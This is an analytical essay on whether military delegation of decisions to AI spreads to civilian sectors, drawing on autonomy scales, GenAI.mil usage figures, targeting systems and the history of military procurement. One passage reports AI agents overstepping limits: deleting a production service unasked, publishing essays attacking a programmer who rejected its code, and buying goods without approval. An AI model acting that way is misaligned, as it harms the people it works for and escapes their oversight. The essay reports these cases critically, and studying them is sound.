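# Whether Military Use of AI Pulls Civilian Sectors Toward Automation

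## The claim and its four steps

Armed forces have often bought new technology before most other customers, and some of what they paid for later became ordinary civilian equipment. American military spending contributed a good deal to the development of the jet airliner and the nuclear power station. The practice of letting artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions that people used to make might spread from military to civilian use in the same way. Governments have begun to limit this practice in civilian life, but many of the limits, including those in the European Union's AI Act, do not apply to the armed forces.

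Suppose a country requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, a loan officer to sign every loan refusal, and an official to read the file before a benefits agency stops a payment. AI may suggest the diagnosis and score the loan application. The army is exempt from these rules. It uses software to sort intelligence reports, order spare parts and rank targets, and people check the software's output less each year. Ten years later, would the doctor, the loan officer and the official still be making the decisions themselves?

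The rules in this example are civilian limits, which are any laws, licence conditions, professional rules or contract terms that restrict handing decisions to AI outside the armed forces. The army is part of the exempt sector, which consists of the military and national-security bodies that a civilian limit does not apply to, and their suppliers when working for them.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have long graded automation this way, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a five-level scale that suits office work better. They name each level after the role left to the person and illustrate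 every level with the same request, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Role of the person | What the software does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct the whole job |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the person analyses data | Edit the plan and take over any part |
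| Consultant | Leads the research and asks which literature to explore further | Comment, pause the work and ask for changes |
| Approver | Picks sources and data itself, and stops only for things like a login or a sign-off on the report's format | Grant or refuse what the software asks for |
| Observer | Writes the full report alone and works around obstacles | Read the activity log and press an off-switch |

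The operator gets advice. The approver lets the software act but must consent to certain steps, and the observer consents to nothing.

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very capable system consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So a hospital could buy the same model as the army and use it only for advice. The spread of military AI products into hospitals would not by itself show that hospitals were using them the way the military does.

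Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems at the scale's approver level, since people who have stopped paying attention may approve things they never meant to. A rule that a doctor must approve each diagnosis could then remain in force even though the software was making the decisions.

### Spin-off and spin-on

Spin-off is the movement of a technology or practice from military to civilian use. The economist Vernon Ruttan (2005) gives the Boeing 707 as an example in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*. In the late 1940s, Boeing's engineers wanted to build a commercial jet but doubted that early sales would cover its development costs. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel B-52 bombers in flight solved the problem.

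Spin-on runs the other way and has become more common in computing. Paul Kaminski, then a US undersecretary of defense, said in conference remarks recorded in the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997) that commercial industry had passed the Defense Department in research spending in 1965 and that the gap had widened since. He thought the department had to build on commercial technology. AI fits this pattern. The think tank Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI firms as increasingly embedded in defence. Maven, a US military targeting system, relied mainly on older image-recognition software until it recently added frontier language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

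The claim about AI is odder than the story of the 707 because the equipment often starts out in civilian hands. A company would have to build a model for general use, the military adopt it and give it more freedom to act, and civilian offices that already had the model then follow the military in giving it more freedom. Such a change in practice is much harder to spot than a new aeroplane.

### The military as a lead user

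In *Lead Users* (1986), the management scholar Eric von Hippel proposed that market research in fast-moving fields should study customers who already face conditions that others will meet later. Companies ask typical customers what they will need, but in these fields typical customers know only today's products. His *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988) sets out the full definition. Lead users have a need months or years before most of the market does, and they stand to benefit significantly from a solution. For example, a factory is a lead user of a process improvement if it badly needs that improvement today and many other factories will need it in two years.

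An army at war seems to fit this description. It has more information than its staff can read, and it gains a great deal from acting on that information before its opponent does. If hospitals and banks are heading for the same overload, the army reached it before them. Mérindol's *New approaches for military innovation in knowledge based economics* draws on 52 interviews in and around the French and American defence establishments and concludes that defence organisations sometimes play this role. Its example is their early use of information technology in the 1970s and 1980s, which also changed practice in civilian markets.

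The fit is also poor in other respects. First, the army's need may never become general. Urban and von Hippel (1986) warn in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* that lead users' needs usually differ somewhat from those of the later market, so a company has to test their ideas on ordinary customers. Their study concerned software for designing circuit boards. Experts from five lead-user firms specified a better system, and a representative sample of users strongly preferred it. The test also included a decoy, a program that one lead user had designed for boards curved in three dimensions to fit inside things like telephone handsets. Urban and von Hippel suspected that most users would have no use for it. Military delegation could turn out to have wide appeal, like the better system, or to meet a need that few civilians share, like the curved-board program, since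 a loan officer, for example, has no enemy to outpace.

An army is also a very large buyer, so a defence ministry can change a market simply by spending, whereas von Hippel's lead users matter because of what they know. Mérindol separates the two roles and calls the ministry an "owner" when its engineers specify a weapon system and help its contractors design it. An owner might make some kind of AI cheap or standard even if no civilian would have asked for it.

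Finally, an army faces no market test. One firm in Urban and von Hippel's survey put more than 25 person-years into building its own design software. Because the firm was spending its own money, its choice is some evidence that the software was worth having. A military purchase is weaker evidence, because taxpayers carry the cost of failure and secrecy hides the results. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) makes this part of its case for treating military AI as an "abnormal" technology. Military habits could therefore spread without having proved their worth, but civilian managers who answer for their own losses also have good reason not to copy them.

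### What has to be true

The claim that military use of AI pulls civilian life toward automation breaks into four steps:

1. The exempt sector delegates earlier than civilians do, or delegates more.
2. Something carries over into civilian life, whether lower costs, technical standards, trained people or supplier firms.
3. What carries over includes delegation itself, and not only equipment.
4. Civilian limits give way instead of holding.

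The claim requires all four steps to hold. If each step had a 70% chance of holding and the steps were independent, the whole claim would have only about a 24% chance. They are probably not independent, because an army far ahead of civilians has more to pass on, so the figure only illustrates how quickly a chain of plausible steps gets weaker. The second step needs just one of its routes to work. If military buying did not make AI cheaper, people and contractors could still bring the practice into civilian sectors.

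Evidence that armed forces have kept AI in an advisory role, or given it more control only after civilian firms did, would count against the first step. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the US military can transform itself with AI in the near future, especially where AI has to control physical machines. Carnegie also reports that Maven is accelerating targeting in Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Faster targeting does not necessarily mean that the military has delegated decisions to AI, and the number of targets does not show who decided on each strike or how carefully.

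The second step would fail if barriers separated the military and civilian sectors, as most scholars long believed. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) describes three channels, identified by the economist David Mowery, through which defence spending contributes to civilian innovation: it pays for laboratories and researchers, its purchases let producers grow and improve, and it adds to the knowledge that later inventors use. The prevailing view was that secrecy, export controls, extreme performance requirements and burdensome accounting rules kept most of these benefits inside the defence industry. Schmid tested that view on patents held by organisations that serve the military and found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. This leaves no good general reason to dismiss the second step, but patents cover only inventions,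 so the result does not show whether the habit of leaving decisions to machines also spreads. Ruttan doubted that military buying would again be an important source of technologies as broad as the computer, but this matters less here because the claim does not require the military to have invented AI.

The third step looks the most vulnerable. It would fail if civilian employers took on military-tested software, or staff who had learned to use it in the military, but still made the decisions themselves. Banks and hospitals may also delegate more simply because AI has become better and cheaper, and would have done so without any military use. Ruttan faced the same difficulty with older technologies. He judged that nuclear power would not have been developed without the military, but left open whether the mature propeller airliner would have arrived before the Second World War without military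 demand. Delegation in banking looks more like the airliner, because banks have their own reasons to want it. A rise in both military and civilian delegation would therefore be weak evidence that one caused the other. Better evidence would be a traceable path, such as a contract clause copied from a military agreement, or a default setting that a supplier wrote for the army and never changed for its other customers.

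Limits that stayed in force, or grew stricter, while military use expanded would count against the fourth step. Nuclear power is again a useful case. America's commercial reactors descend from the Navy's 1950 decision to build a reactor for submarines, yet safety, health and environmental concerns helped stop the industry's expansion by the end of the 1970s. Utilities ordered no new American plants between 1978 and when Ruttan wrote. Civilian resistance was not the only cause, since construction costs had also quadrupled in little more than a decade, after adjusting for inflation. It will be harder to tell whether a limit on AI has held, because people can stop making the decisions even if the law stays the same. A legislature can repeal a rule in public, but a regulator can also stop enforcing it, or the doctor can start approving with a click and no real review.

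### The link to gradual disempowerment

The claim matters most to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that humanity loses influence over its institutions through many separate decisions to automate, without any AI system seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines take over those roles, citizens can still vote and shop, but governments and companies have less reason to care what they want. This can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to push states toward early adoption, and they expect a loss of human influence in one part of society to spread to others. They also warn that rules requiring human oversight are much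 less effective when some countries do not adopt them. Exempting the military would create a similar problem within a single country. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Commercial competition could also cause the same loss of influence without military involvement. If the four steps hold, military exemptions would speed up that loss, and civilian rules alone would protect against it less than they appear to.

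Nobody appears to have tested the four steps together. The journalist Raluca Besliu (2026) comes closest to arguing the whole claim in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Besliu reports warnings from researchers and campaigners that AI built under the military exemption could move into civilian use without having met civilian standards for data and oversight. One of them, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, sees a "continuous demand" for adapting security technology to other fields. These warnings cover much of the second step and touch on the fourth, but they are mainly about systems and the data behind them. Neither they nor the work of Sullivan and Schmid treats delegation itself as what spreads. Sullivan argues the first step but does not take up the spread to civilians, and Schmid measured the spread of inventions.

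## Whether armed forces are ahead in delegating work to AI

In "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be gradual and uneven, as it was for electricity and the internet, because organisations are cautious, regulation slows them down, and fitting a new system into established work is expensive. But they treat military AI separately, saying it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy and writes in a personal capacity, tries to supply that analysis. He thinks that the pressures that make civilian organisations careful with AI are weaker in armed forces, and that some even make armed forces less careful.

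### Why an army might delegate sooner

Sullivan first considers how rivalry pushes armed forces to adopt AI. Hospitals can choose from many mature AI tools, but doctors often prefer the methods they know, and a doctor who relies on an AI output that is not yet part of standard practice may be liable for any harm. Doctors therefore lose little by waiting, whereas a commander who waits may face an enemy who already uses AI. Since nobody knows how much AI will matter in a war, planners prepare for the worst case, in which it matters a great deal and the other side has it first. Procurement rules also let them move faster, for example through "urgent needs" authorisations for experimental equipment.

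Sullivan next argues that a company that rushes out a bad hiring tool faces lawsuits and lost reputation, whereas the consequences of a military failure fall largely on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians near the fighting. His clearest example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which foreign companies test weapons at the front. The companies get combat feedback almost at once, and Ukrainians bear the risk if a weapon fails. His financial example is less convincing. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Sullivan thinks no business would accept the likely losses. But any large buyer that cannot tell which supplier will be best has a good reason to try several.

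Finally, secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. Judges notice when a chatbot has invented a legal citation, and rejected applicants can sue over a biased hiring tool. But after an airstrike, often nobody can establish who was in the building. Sullivan cites military research that traces about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. A recurring cause of these errors was analysts' tendency to see what they expected. Classification keeps the records from outside researchers, and governments can invoke state secrets in court. A bad system could stay in use for years because nobody with both the power and the motive to remove it sees the evidence against it.

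These are good reasons to expect armed forces to adopt AI early, but they are not measurements of adoption. The result also depends on which civilian sector is used for comparison. Sullivan's main example is health care, where professional caution and liability are unusually strong. Both are much weaker in software companies, so comparing armed forces with them could give the opposite result.

### The order to move faster

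The pressure Sullivan describes is clear in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. (President Trump gave the US Defense Department this name by executive order, though only Congress can officially change the name.) In the memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He tells it to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what the people responsible for them intend.

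Hegseth backs this up with deadlines and money. Seven "pace-setting projects" each get a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. These agents are to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's cost-assessment director will review exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems for "resourcing adjustment".

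Sullivan reads that last rule as a penalty for units that adopt AI too slowly, and he sees nothing like it in the private sector, where many firms each set their own pace. The contrast is narrower than he suggests. It holds for whole sectors, since nobody can give such an order to every hospital or every bank, but a chief executive can give it to a single company.

The memo is much clearer about using AI than about delegating to it. Its public text does not tell anyone to remove a human approval, and Agent Network is for "decision support". A unit could probably satisfy the rule on exercises with software that only gives advice. Classified annexes cover some of the initiatives and may go further. Hegseth also directs that continued funding for AI systems depend largely on figures for usage and mission impact. This gives the officials who run those systems a reason to report high numbers,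 which calls for caution with the figures that follow.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives its three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. An official says in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in January 2025, mostly models built in-house.

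The portal has grown quickly since then. It had more than 1.2 million users in April 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

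The counts do not fit together well. At the conference Harper covered, in the same week as the two-million figure, another senior official said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. The 1.7 million may be July's total. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had reported 1.5 million *daily* users, three times the official's September figure. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) described adoption in June as still under 50%. An increase of 1,775% on 80,000 comes to 1.5 million, so both journalists probably used the same total, and "daily" looks like a mistake.

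Even a perfect count of users would reveal little about how much work they delegate. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of an email counts as one user, and so does someone who has it write a whole report and sends the report unread. Some staff may also use AI because of pressure from above. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said at the conference covered by DefenseScoop that staff were "pressurized to use it". He added that he cared more about gains in efficiency than about the share of staff on the platform. But he doubted that there would always be hard figures for those gains, any more than there were when word processors replaced typewriters.

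The number of custom agents is a more relevant measure. In March 2026 the department gave its staff Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people who cannot program build an agent by describing what they want. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, a Pentagon official says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The official also counted 1.1 million sessions, each being one person using one agent once, with a current average of about 180,000 a week.

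The session count works out to fewer than two uses per agent per week, so many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped. Even if a different person had started every session, only about 15% of the portal's 1.2 million users would have used an agent in a given week.

Most of the known tasks are paperwork. Breaking Defense lists after-action reports and "staff estimates" of what an operation would require among the most popular. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds turning images into memos and building apps to analyse financial data. The agents produce drafts, and a person is supposed to review each one before submitting it. The statistics record one session whether an officer treats the draft as advice and rewrites it or delegates the report by skimming the draft and sending it.

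This also weakens one of Sullivan's comparisons. He says that no government seems eager to let platforms like GenAI.mil distribute civil benefits, and takes this as a sign that civilians are more careful. But an agent that drafts a staff estimate does not decide who gets anything, so a fairer comparison would be with a chatbot that helps write letters in a benefits office.

### Targeting

The most consequential work that armed forces have handed over to AI appears to be targeting. According to Sullivan, the Israel Defense Forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI systems called Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"). If the daily rate lasted all year, the total would rise about 700-fold. Part of the increase may reflect the war, since an army looks harder for targets when it is fighting. But a change this large suggests that software took over much of the search.

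Critics have questioned the quality of the targets the systems produced, and Sullivan thinks outsiders cannot settle the dispute. He also makes an argument that holds even if every target was lawful. The law of armed conflict prohibits a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and this test applies to each strike separately. More targets mean more strikes that can pass the test, so total civilian deaths can rise steeply without anyone breaking the rule. Delegating the search for targets can therefore change the outcome of a war even if a person still approves every strike.

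The American counterpart is Maven, the targeting system introduced in the previous section. A Pentagon official said in September that it has more than 100,000 users, according to another report by Harper. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites figures for its speed from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. According to the official, image-recognition software raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude, which streamlined the operators' work, raised it to 5,000.

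How much this leaves software to decide depends on how long people spend on each target. At an hour each, 5,000 targets would take more than 600 reviewers a full eight-hour day. Fifty reviewers would have less than five minutes per target, and at that speed their approval might mean very little. Neither Sullivan nor Steckler reports how many reviewers there are or how long they take. In the first weeks of the Iran war, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. If Maven was running near full speed, something other than processing limited the number of strikes, perhaps careful review or a shortage of aircraft and bombs.

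### What holds armed forces back

Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment makes the most detailed case that armed forces are not ahead. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, draws on his own experience and on interviews with defence officials, Ukrainian soldiers, people in the defence industry and academics. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. His running example is the autonomous drone, which can navigate and make decisions without a human controller.

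Some of these obstacles limit how much equipment an army has and are little evidence of how much it delegates to AI. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, for instance, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds. An army with too few drones might still give the ones it has a lot of autonomy.

The war in Ukraine is a better test because the motive to automate is very strong there. Electronic jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so a drone that needed no pilot would be much harder to stop. Ukraine also now approves new unmanned systems in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years. Yet Steckler reports that every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The software handles narrower jobs, and on some drones it can finish the flight to a target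 the pilot has already chosen if the link fails. According to a think-tank report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

Rivalry gives armies a stronger reason to delegate work to AI than hospitals have, but it also makes some tasks harder to delegate. Armies at war have reason to use whatever works, and in Ukraine people still fly drones better than the available software does. The enemy also tries to fool military software, a problem that a program reading X-rays does not face. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable decoys and fake bunkers, and US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

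Steckler's account of the Shadow drone also complicates Sullivan's point about secrecy. The US Army spent more than a decade trying to pair the Shadow with Apache helicopters, but the drone could not keep up with them, and some units deployed without theirs. The Army persisted until 2025 because it promoted officers who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to complain. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme. Poor feedback might keep bad AI in service, as Sullivan expects, but in this case it kept the Army using drones as helpers for helicopter pilots when it could have been working out what drones could do by themselves.

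Commanders can also decline to use AI. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat, a kind of hesitation familiar to many companies.

Human approval is the last of Steckler's obstacles, and he expects it to remain in the near term. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but largely lets those in charge decide what is appropriate. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits did not involve AI, but they show how much the burden of an approval step can vary while the step itself stays in place.

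Steckler says he chose a hard case. Drones have to carry their computers and batteries through bad weather and enemy jamming, whereas software for planning or intelligence runs in an office. He thinks such software will be easier to adopt and is already common in strategic planning and intelligence analysis. A war against an equal opponent would also remove much of the political and bureaucratic resistance. The Pentagon already weakened one check on adoption in May 2025, when it cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. Steckler's study gives good reason to doubt that the US military will soon hand combat over to machines, but it is weaker evidence about desk work, the kind of work a bank or benefits agency would be most likely to copy.

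### Models from commercial laboratories

The US military gets its most advanced AI models from companies that built them for general use. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A contract dispute kept Claude off the portal. The department advertised its version of ChatGPT as "a familiar commercial experience", and staff can use it for jobs such as filling out travel forms. This is spin-on, in the sense defined in the previous section, and it came three years after the public began using generative AI products in late 2022.

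Pentagon leaders do not claim to have been ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, has stressed that the department historically under-deployed AI. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War set a goal of running the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If it meets that goal, soldiers will still get each model up to a month after the public does.

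Employees of AI companies can use a new model before its release. They also know its weaknesses better than any other user and do not need military security authorisation to try it on their own work. These advantages make it quite likely that they delegate more of their daily work to AI than soldiers do, but do not show how much more.

Armed forces are adopting some of the AI companies' working habits along with their models. In his memo, Hegseth credits America's commercial lead in AI to competition among small teams with open measures of success, and orders the department to work the same way. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) had already raised the possibility that private development would spread military AI quickly and leave the first country to adopt it with only a small advantage. By the same reasoning, armed forces may have little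 chance to get far ahead of civilians who can buy the same models.

But armed forces could still be ahead in delegation despite a late start, because an army could give the same model more freedom than a bank does. Finding out whether this has happened requires comparing the same kind of task in both sectors.

### The same tasks in both sectors

In office work, the military appears to be following civilian employers. Its staff got versions of the same commercial tools later, and the department expects them to check what the tools write. The planned uses go further. Google's agents are meant to automate routine jobs across the whole workforce, starting on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). But the known uses so far would be ordinary in many civilian offices.

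Some software companies have gone further than that. An Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a service in order to rebuild it as an upgrade, without asking anyone, and the service was down for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and Breaking Defense retells it along with two others. In one, an agent published essays attacking a programmer who had rejected its changes to some code. In the other, an agent running a vending machine for the *Wall Street Journal* bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". Sceptics collect such stories because they went wrong, so they don't show how common this much freedom is. But they show civilians letting agents delete, publish and spend without approval, which is more than the Pentagon's report-drafting agents are known to do.

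The stories also suggest why anyone might hold back from delegating work to AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that usually gets an upgrade right can still occasionally delete the service, and an average score would not show that.

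Civilians are also ahead with autonomous vehicles. Waymo's cars drive themselves on roads that the company has validated, with remote staff advising them in difficult situations, while Ukrainian drone pilots do most of the flying themselves. The tasks differ greatly, since Waymo's cars don't face signal jamming or gunfire, and the company has over 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where they operate. Steckler concludes that if Waymo still needs human help on familiar streets, autonomy in combat will be harder.

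The military is ahead in relying on software to sort cases when lives are at stake, as it does in targeting. Civilians have long let software sort huge numbers of cases, sometimes with more freedom than Maven is publicly known to have. A bank's fraud system, for example, can block a card payment without asking anyone. But a phone call can fix a blocked payment, while a wrong target can be a house full of people. Civilian employers already know that software can sort cases quickly, but they might learn from the military that an institution can rely on it in matters of life and death and keep operating. The military also has more power to make people use AI, since no civilian authority can tell three million people to use it and tie budgets to their doing so.

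For much of the rest, outsiders cannot tell whether armed forces are ahead. Data on how long people spend reviewing the software's output, and how often they reject it, would help more than any count of users. Companies have little reason to publish such data, and secrecy makes it even harder to get from armed forces. After an American airstrike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 175 children and teachers, the military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not link the strike to AI. But if software had put the school on a target list, the public would probably learn of it only if the investigators chose to publish that. An official told the conference Harper covered that the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where outsiders would be able to see even less of how people use them.

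## Military buying and the cost of new technology

New technology is often too expensive for civilians at first. An army that badly needs a device will pay a price that a factory or hospital would not. Filling its orders gives manufacturers practice, which can lower their costs until civilians can afford the device too. If this happened with AI, civilian employers could automate more work sooner, even if they never hired veterans or copied military rules.

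### The learning curve

Economists call the regular fall in unit cost as total output grows the learning curve. A common formula for it is:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − r)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and C(n) is the cost of unit number n. Each time total output doubles, the cost per unit falls by a share r, which the logarithm converts into the exponent b. If r is 20%, b is about 0.32.

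An invented example shows how a military buyer could open a civilian market. Suppose the first unit costs 100 and r is 20%, so the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the thousandth about 11. Suppose manufacturers sell at cost, the army will pay any price, and civilians will pay no more than 15. The army is the only customer until about unit 360, when the cost reaches 15 and civilians start buying. By then the army has spent about 7,900, which is 2,500 more than the same units would have cost at 15 each.

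The civilian market can't start unless somebody pays that extra 2,500. The army could pay it, but investors might also cover the early losses if they expected to recover the money later by selling thousands of units to civilians.

Now suppose the army is a small customer in a market that civilians already keep going. If it has bought 1% of all the units made so far, taking its purchases away would raise the unit cost by only about 0.3%. The effect grows with the army's share:

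| Army's share of all units made so far | Rise in unit cost without the army's purchases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 68% |

These figures assume that civilians would have bought just as much without the army, which can't be right if the army had to buy first. In the example, the army's 360 units are only 1% of the total once manufacturers have made 36,000, but those early purchases started the civilian market. A small military share can therefore matter much more if the army bought early than if it bought late.

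The formula describes a pattern of falling costs without explaining it. Costs may fall because manufacturers learn from practice, but also because materials get cheaper or scientists make discoveries. Military orders may contribute little to the last two causes, so the formula can overstate how much the orders lower costs.

A lower price could also weaken the case for human review. Suppose a benefits agency spends $1 on software and $5 on an official's time for each file. If the price of the software halves, the official's share of the cost rises from 83% to 91%, and a manager who wants further savings has little left to cut except the official's time. This would happen whatever made the software cheaper, so the effect of military buying depends on how much of the fall in price it caused.

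### Semiconductors, lasers and the Boeing 707

Semiconductors fit the learning-curve story well. Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor in December 1947 during research meant to improve communication equipment, but many of the early customers were military. Ruttan (2006) reports in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that defence still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960, and that military demand dominated the market well into the 1970s. If defence had also bought 80% of all semiconductors made up to 1960, and costs fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, semiconductors would have cost about two-thirds more without military buying. The true figure could be quite different, because the 80% share of all production and the 20% rate are both assumptions.

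However, the US Army also funded research and factories. By 1953 its Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and that year it underwrote a large transistor factory. By the mid-1950s it was also subsidising plants at General Electric, RCA and other companies. The military's policy of "second sourcing", or having more than one company able to supply the same part, spread knowledge and helped new firms enter the industry. The research money and subsidies, as well as the orders, may have lowered costs, and Ruttan does not separate their effects.

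The laser went through a similar early phase. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) describes how several military agencies funded rival teams racing to build one. Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, won in May 1960. Private demand took years to develop. Throughout the 1960s, government orders allowed company laboratories to improve lasers and make them on a larger scale, and the Defense Department still accounted for 63.4% of the market in 1969.

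Growth in military orders for lasers then slowed in the early 1970s, and companies turned to civilian uses that promised quicker returns, such as cutting and welding. By the 1980s, lasers were in supermarket scanners and printers. The order of events suggests that a big military customer can sustain a technology while keeping its engineers busy with military work, so civilians might get the full benefit only when that customer scales back its buying.

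The Boeing 707 benefited in a different way, because the Air Force's tanker contract helped cover the cost of design, which a company has to pay before it sells any planes. The 747 also came partly out of military work. In 1965 Boeing lost an Air Force competition for a large transport plane to Lockheed, and it used its losing design as the starting point for the airliner.

Ruttan uses these cases and others, including nuclear power and the internet, to argue that the commercial development of six "general-purpose" technologies, ones that many industries use, would have come much later without the military. He particularly emphasizes military purchases because they "drove new technologies rapidly down their learning curves". He thinks private investors could not have done the same, because the gains from such technologies spread too widely for one firm to collect and few investors will wait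 ten or twenty years for a return.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Ruttan's critics say he never properly compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, objects that Ruttan follows the aeroplane "as it developed, rather than as it might have developed". By 1914 Zeppelin airships had carried some 40,000 passengers. In the First World War they proved easier to shoot down than aeroplanes, which matters much less to an airline. Brauer suggests that military money may have diverted aviation for 80 years toward designs that suited soldiers and held back civilian progress.

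The general worry is reasonable, even if few passengers would now choose an airship over a jet. A large early buyer can make one design cheap while a better one stays expensive because too few have been made. Brauer suspects that this happened with computers too. He also doubts that armed forces are reliably early buyers of new technology. He notes that the American military was slow to give up propeller planes until Soviet jet fighters beat its bombers in the Korean War.

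Brauer's point about semiconductors is a weaker objection to the cost argument. He says that the industry grew out of civilian research and that the military was "merely the most important early adopter". That counts against the idea that the military created the industry. But the cost argument relies on the learning curve, which only requires that the military was an important early adopter, and Brauer accepts that it was.

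The economic historian Robert Higgs, in a 2006 review that appears in Mises Wire's *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, objects that Ruttan seems to have picked industries in which he already knew the government had played a large part. Higgs finds it unsurprising that jets arrived sooner because the government spent lavishly on them ("Well, yes, of course"). He wants to know whether the military and commercial benefits together were worth the money, which case histories cannot show.

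Ruttan had a partial answer. In a passage that Higgs quotes, he doubts that economists have or can get rigorous statistical evidence on the economic effects of defence spending, and he thinks careful histories of individual cases work better for now. He also concedes in his lecture that the military programmes were "inordinately expensive". Schmid points out that Ruttan partly addressed the missing comparison by estimating when each technology would have arrived without military funding. He put the first web browser in 2002 instead of 1990, for example.

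Such dates are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them. They make the claim more modest, because civilians in Ruttan's alternative history still get the browser, but twelve years late. A similar delay in cheap AI could matter a great deal to limits on civilian use, because it would give legislators more time to write rules before employers had a strong financial reason to oppose them.

### Studies of patents and research spending

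Statistical studies can make the comparison that case histories lack, at least for inventions. Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, matched the Pentagon's main contracts from 1966 to 2003 to the accounts and patents of American listed companies. Because the Pentagon tends to hire companies that are already inventive, Draca looked at what each company had sold to the military ten years earlier and how Pentagon spending on those products later changed. When the Reagan administration bought more missiles, for example, an established missile maker could expect more money whether or not it had become more inventive.

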